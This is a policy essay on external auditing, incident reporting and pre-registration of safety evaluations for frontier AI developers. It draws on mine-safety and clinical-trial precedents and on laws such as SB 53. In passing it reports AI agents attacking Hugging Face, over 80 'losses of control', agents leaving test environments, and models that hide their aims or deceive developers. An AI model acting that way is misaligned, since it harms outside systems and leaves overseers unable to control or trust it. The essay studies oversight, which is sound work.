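Access determines which claims an evaluator can check. With only the public version of a model, outsiders can measure how often its filters fail, but they cannot see how the model behaves without filters or whether the developer left unfavorable tests out of its report. In 2025 Anthropic gave the British and American institutes access to versions of its models with fewer protections. The institutes found ways around the filters, and the company redesigned part of its defenses in response.

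Without the right to publish, a developer could commission five reviews and release only the two it liked, and readers would not know that the other three existed. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the factory, so the factory could not hide a bad one. AI developers could make reviews similarly hard to hide by announcing each one before it begins, along with the evaluator's name and the questions it will examine.

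In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI audits that would give outsiders deep, secure access to a company's private information. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. With these levels, readers would at least know whether an auditor had spent two weeks on a narrow question or worked inside the company all year.

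Copying Gujarat's system directly would be affordable. If six developers each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, the fund would have $120 million for audits, and each contribution would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic earned in its third quarter. Finding independent auditors would be harder, because few organizations can test frontier models, and many of the qualified people once worked for a developer and may still own its shares. US rules forbid a financial auditor's team to own shares in the company it audits, and safety evaluators would need a similar rule now that developers are going public.

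With so few reports, random checks would also have to be more frequent. If a Gujarat team falsified its readings at 15 factories, and each factory had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, the engineers had a 96% chance of checking at least one of them. At the same rate, an evaluator that wrote three dishonest safety reports would have only a 49% chance of having any of them checked. A second team would probably have to repeat some tests from every report, and the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model for that team to test.

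The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might evaluate their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. It examines a proposed framework that would require models to be evaluated by the American institute before release. The American institute could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so it would have little effect if it were understaffed.

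### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four parts: controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else.

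This closely resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's arrangement for financial reporting. The main thing missing is public oversight of the auditors, which Gipper and colleagues found made investors trust the accounts more.

The companies set deadlines at a meeting with government officials on 3 December. By the end of the year, they must hire outside auditors and set up internal teams to check their models' safety, and announce how they will introduce the controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the same date.

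The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Those standards are internal ones for the developers' controls, not professional standards for the auditors. An auditor hired before the standards exist might help write them. Its expertise would be useful, but it would then be judging its own work.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from rules requiring accredited firms.

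Breaking the promise carries no stated penalty, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) quotes President Trump calling it "morally binding". The accord may still gain some legal force indirectly. If a listed developer tells investors that an independent auditor has approved its safeguards when the auditor examined only two of them, investors could argue that the statement was a half-truth.

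The internal teams will need protection as well. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The board committee could help if the teams can report to it without going through the executives who want to launch the product. Independent directors hire financial auditors for the same reason.

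OpenAI could be the first of these developers to go public with a safety auditor in place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay its IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An audit report published before the offering would give investors information that buyers of SpaceX's and Anthropic's shares never had. But the auditor would also be under the most pressure then, since an unfavorable report could postpone a sale worth tens of billions of dollars. In the mining case, Vale allegedly removed auditors who threatened its dam certificates while it was raising money from investors.

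### Auditing without an agreed measure of safety

Gujarat's engineers could catch a false reading because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution and what the legal limit was. AI safety has no such agreement, so if one evaluator rates the risk from a misaligned model "low" and another rates it "moderate", a third cannot settle the matter by measuring again. Critics can fairly object that an audit would then lend authority to one firm's opinion, and that developers would look for the one whose opinion suited them best.

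Even without an agreed measure of risk, an auditor can check much of a safety report, including whether the developer ran the tests it describes, reported every trial, and tested the same model it released. These checks would catch many of the selective reports and flattering test settings that make true scores misleading. They would also discourage developers from quietly shortening their tests, because the auditor would see how long the testing took.

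An auditor can also compare a developer's conduct with its safety framework. This shows whether the company kept its promises but not whether they were adequate. A company can revise a promise it finds inconvenient, so the auditor would have to state which version of the framework it used and what had changed since the last audit.

Financial audits also began before there were detailed standards. US law required listed companies to have audited accounts from the 1930s, but the accounting profession published its first official guidance on how to prepare them only in 1939. Auditors at the time did not have to count inventory or ask customers to confirm what they owed. In 1938, investigators discovered that more than a fifth of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist, and the profession soon made both checks standard. AI auditors could develop their methods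 in the same way, but learning what to check from failures is much more dangerous when a failure could kill people.

Industry bodies have started to write standards for narrower questions. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's security controls, with technical tests that assessors run on AI agents every quarter. Such tests are more useful for finding ordinary failures, like an agent that leaks customers' data, than for judging whether a model hides its aims.

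Making safety auditors liable, as financial auditors are, would give them a reason to be careful, but it might also drive them away. Section 11 liability covers any professional who agrees to let a company cite their report in its registration statement. In 2010 Congress removed credit rating agencies' exemption from this liability. The agencies refused to let companies cite their ratings, sales of some bonds stalled, and the SEC quickly allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. A safety auditor would have even more reason to refuse, because without agreed standards it would struggle to show a court that it had taken proper care.

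## Mandatory safety data, incident reports and trial registration

US mines became safer after a law required their publicly traded owners to include safety records in their reports to investors, even though the government already published the same records online. The law, which was meant to protect miners rather than shareholders, is the closest precedent for making AI developers put safety information in their securities filings.

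### Mine-safety records in investor filings

After the 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's mine, Congress added a mine-safety rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets. Any company that owns a US mine and files reports with the SEC must list in them its serious safety violations, proposed fines, related legal actions and deaths. If an inspector orders the company to deal with an imminent danger, it must tell investors within four business days. The usual materiality test does not apply, so the company must report these violations even when they are too small to matter to investors.

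*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Suppose violations fell from 100 to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 90 in the second. Better equipment or other industry-wide changes could explain a drop of 10 in both groups, so the estimated effect of the rule is the further drop of 10 in the first group.

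The study's 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, covers 2,726 mines subject to the rule and about 23,500 others. At the mines subject to the rule, violations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

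Public anger after the explosion might have pushed listed owners to improve anyway, but the two groups had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters and applied to every mine. Inspectors might also have started recording serious violations as minor ones to spare companies from reporting them. Minor violations did not increase, so this probably doesn't explain the result. The injury figures are less certain because mine operators report injuries themselves and may have begun to report fewer.

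The regulator's website had listed violations since 2000, but few people visited it. It also listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary, so investors had to work out which mines a company owned and add up their records. Companies now did this for them in the new filings, and top executives had to certify the results.

Investors reacted to the filings. When a company reported an imminent danger order, its shares fell by 0.41% on average, although the median fall was half as large. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.41% is $41 million, more than a quarter of the total fines the regulator imposed on the industry in 2011. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

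Gilje and Wittry, who found that coal mines become more dangerous under listed owners, consider the two studies complementary. Disclosure can make listed owners more careful than they would otherwise be, but those owners may still take more risks than private ones.

A similar rule could require listed AI developers to report safety incidents every quarter. But mine owners report violations that federal inspectors have recorded, while AI developers mostly find and count their own incidents. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

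### Choosing the measure before the result

Medical researchers use trial registration to stop companies from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the best result. If a company tests a useless heart drug on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will make the drug look effective. Registration requires the company to state in a public registry, before it knows the results, which outcome will decide whether the drug works.

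*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

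Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to add benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before the registry opened in 2000. Their researchers must have registered partway through, and may already have chosen the main outcome in a private plan. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

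Researchers often fail to follow the registration rules. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that had to publish their results in the US registry within a year of finishing. Only 41% met the deadline, and only 64% had reported at all. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any. In 2019 Goldacre and other colleagues found that only nine of 67 trials in leading medical journals had reported their outcomes as planned. Registration made it possible to detect the departures from the plans, but the journals had missed them.

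### Registering an AI evaluation

To register a hacking test, a developer would name the exact version of the model, the tasks, the tools allowed, the number of attempts and what counts as success. It would also state which result crosses a threshold in its safety framework and when it will publish. Suppose it registers 50 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and sets the threshold at solving 30% of the tasks at least once. If the model solves 34% at least once but only 12% on the first attempt, the developer can publish both figures but cannot use the 12% to claim the model is below the threshold.

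Developers could evade registration more easily than drug companies can. A large drug trial takes years, so a company can hardly run it in secret first, but a developer can run an AI test overnight, look at the result and then register whichever version of the test suits it. An outside evaluator could prevent this by writing the tasks and keeping them secret until the test, or an auditor could compare the registry with the developer's records of what it ran on its computers.

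Registration should not stop developers from running unplanned tests, because a model may do something dangerous that nobody thought to test for. They could publish such findings, labelled as unplanned. A detailed plan for a biological weapons test might help an attacker, so the developer could give the plan to a government institute and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. People could later use the code to check whether anyone had changed the plan.

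A safety framework already sets thresholds in advance, but the developer can move them, as Anthropic did three times between April and July 2026.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model above the computing threshold, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The summary can appear in a system card (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). As training becomes more efficient, some of the most capable models could fall below the threshold.

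The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and requires them only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. It bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, such as an honest and careful judgment that a risk is "very low".

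Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists examples such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the first year of California's SB 53, and the state did not treat the attack as a reportable incident. An official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it that month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

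OpenAI could also set the terms of the outside investigation into the attack. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, incident reports sent to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the state publishes only an anonymized annual summary. This secrecy might make a company about to sell shares more honest, because a report that investors never see cannot lower the share price. But it also removes the investor pressure that seems to have made mines safer.

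California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. In August the head of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

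California sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

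### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says Illinois has a similar framework and argues that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

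The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign it must report a model's risks and safeguards to the European Commission before releasing the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code counts some cyberattacks as serious incidents, so it comes closer than SB 53 to covering the attack on Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the code applies to experimental models that were not on sale in Europe.

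The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. Its maximum fine is much larger than California's. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the 3% maximum would be $1.2 billion.

No federal law overrides SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. None of the three main proposals from members of Congress to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws, the news site Transformer reported in December 2026. SB 53 allows California to accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

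| | Who sets the measure | Timing | Who sees the information | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety rule | Federal inspectors record violations | Every quarter, or four business days for imminent dangers | Public | Usual penalties for false SEC filings |
| US trial registry | Researchers, before the results | Results within a year of finishing | Public | More than $10,000 a day |
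| SB 53 | Developer | Report with each new model, incidents within 15 days | Reports public, incidents confidential | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Developer | Report with each new model, incidents within 72 hours | Reports public, incidents go to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU act and code | Developer, guided by the code | Report before release, incidents within 2 to 15 days | Mainly the Commission, with some public summaries | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

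The AI laws mostly let developers choose their own measures, so readers cannot easily compare two companies' reports. Even a rule like Regulation G, which makes companies reconcile their own profit measures with standard ones, would first need a standard safety measure. SB 53 is also weaker than a registry on timing, because it gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework. The company could raise a threshold and release a model before outsiders knew about the change.

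### Disclosing harm to other people

Allmendinger and colleagues argue for double materiality, under which companies disclose both the risks to their investors and the harm they may do to others. European sustainability rules already use this principle, though none of their ten topics is specifically about AI. Companies' filings warned of almost none of the harms to society that Allmendinger and colleagues examined. This weakens opponents' argument that harm to others eventually reaches the company through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, so investors will hear about it anyway.

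Publishing evidence of such harms can change AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' systems that classified faces by gender. Within months, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 21% to under 2%. Amazon's system, which Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The three companies had a clear target because outsiders had measured their errors in the same way.

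Disclosure may achieve less when nobody can punish the company for what it reveals. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could hold companies to account for harm to society. The harm would then cost investors money, so companies would have to disclose it under the existing materiality test.

### Cost, security and empty compliance

Burton (2016), in *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors*, criticized the mine-safety rule and similar requirements. Some evidence suggests that such rules are costly. Mines became less productive under the rule, and share prices fell on average when the European Union announced wider social and environmental reporting. But the SEC expected the paperwork to cost little, because companies could copy the data from the mine-safety regulator's website. Most of the cost to mine owners probably came from working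 more safely, which benefited the miners.

Details of how an AI model broke into a network could help attackers. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect security or trade secrets, but a company can also use redactions to hide embarrassing facts. Developers could instead report the number and type of incidents promptly and publish the technical details after fixing the weakness.

Companies may also challenge disclosure rules on free speech grounds. xAI has sued over a different California law, which requires summaries of training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the case as a preview of constitutional arguments. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the part of another Dodd-Frank rule that made companies describe some products as not found to be free of "conflict minerals" from Congo and nearby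 countries. A rule requiring developers to count incidents should be easier to defend than one requiring them to call their own models dangerous.

The objection that companies may comply without disclosing anything useful is harder to answer. Companies responded to SEC guidance on cybersecurity with standard warnings that gave investors little information. SB 53 holds large developers to the commitments in their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague and promise little. Anthropic publishes a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so the law may not bind it to everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

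A dispute in February 2026 showed how unclear wording can protect a company. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

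Legislators could make it harder for developers to satisfy disclosure rules with vague statements by requiring a few standard figures, such as the number of times agents left their test environment and the days of safety testing before each release. Developers would then have a reason to neglect anything the figures don't cover, so an outside body would need to review the list of required figures regularly.
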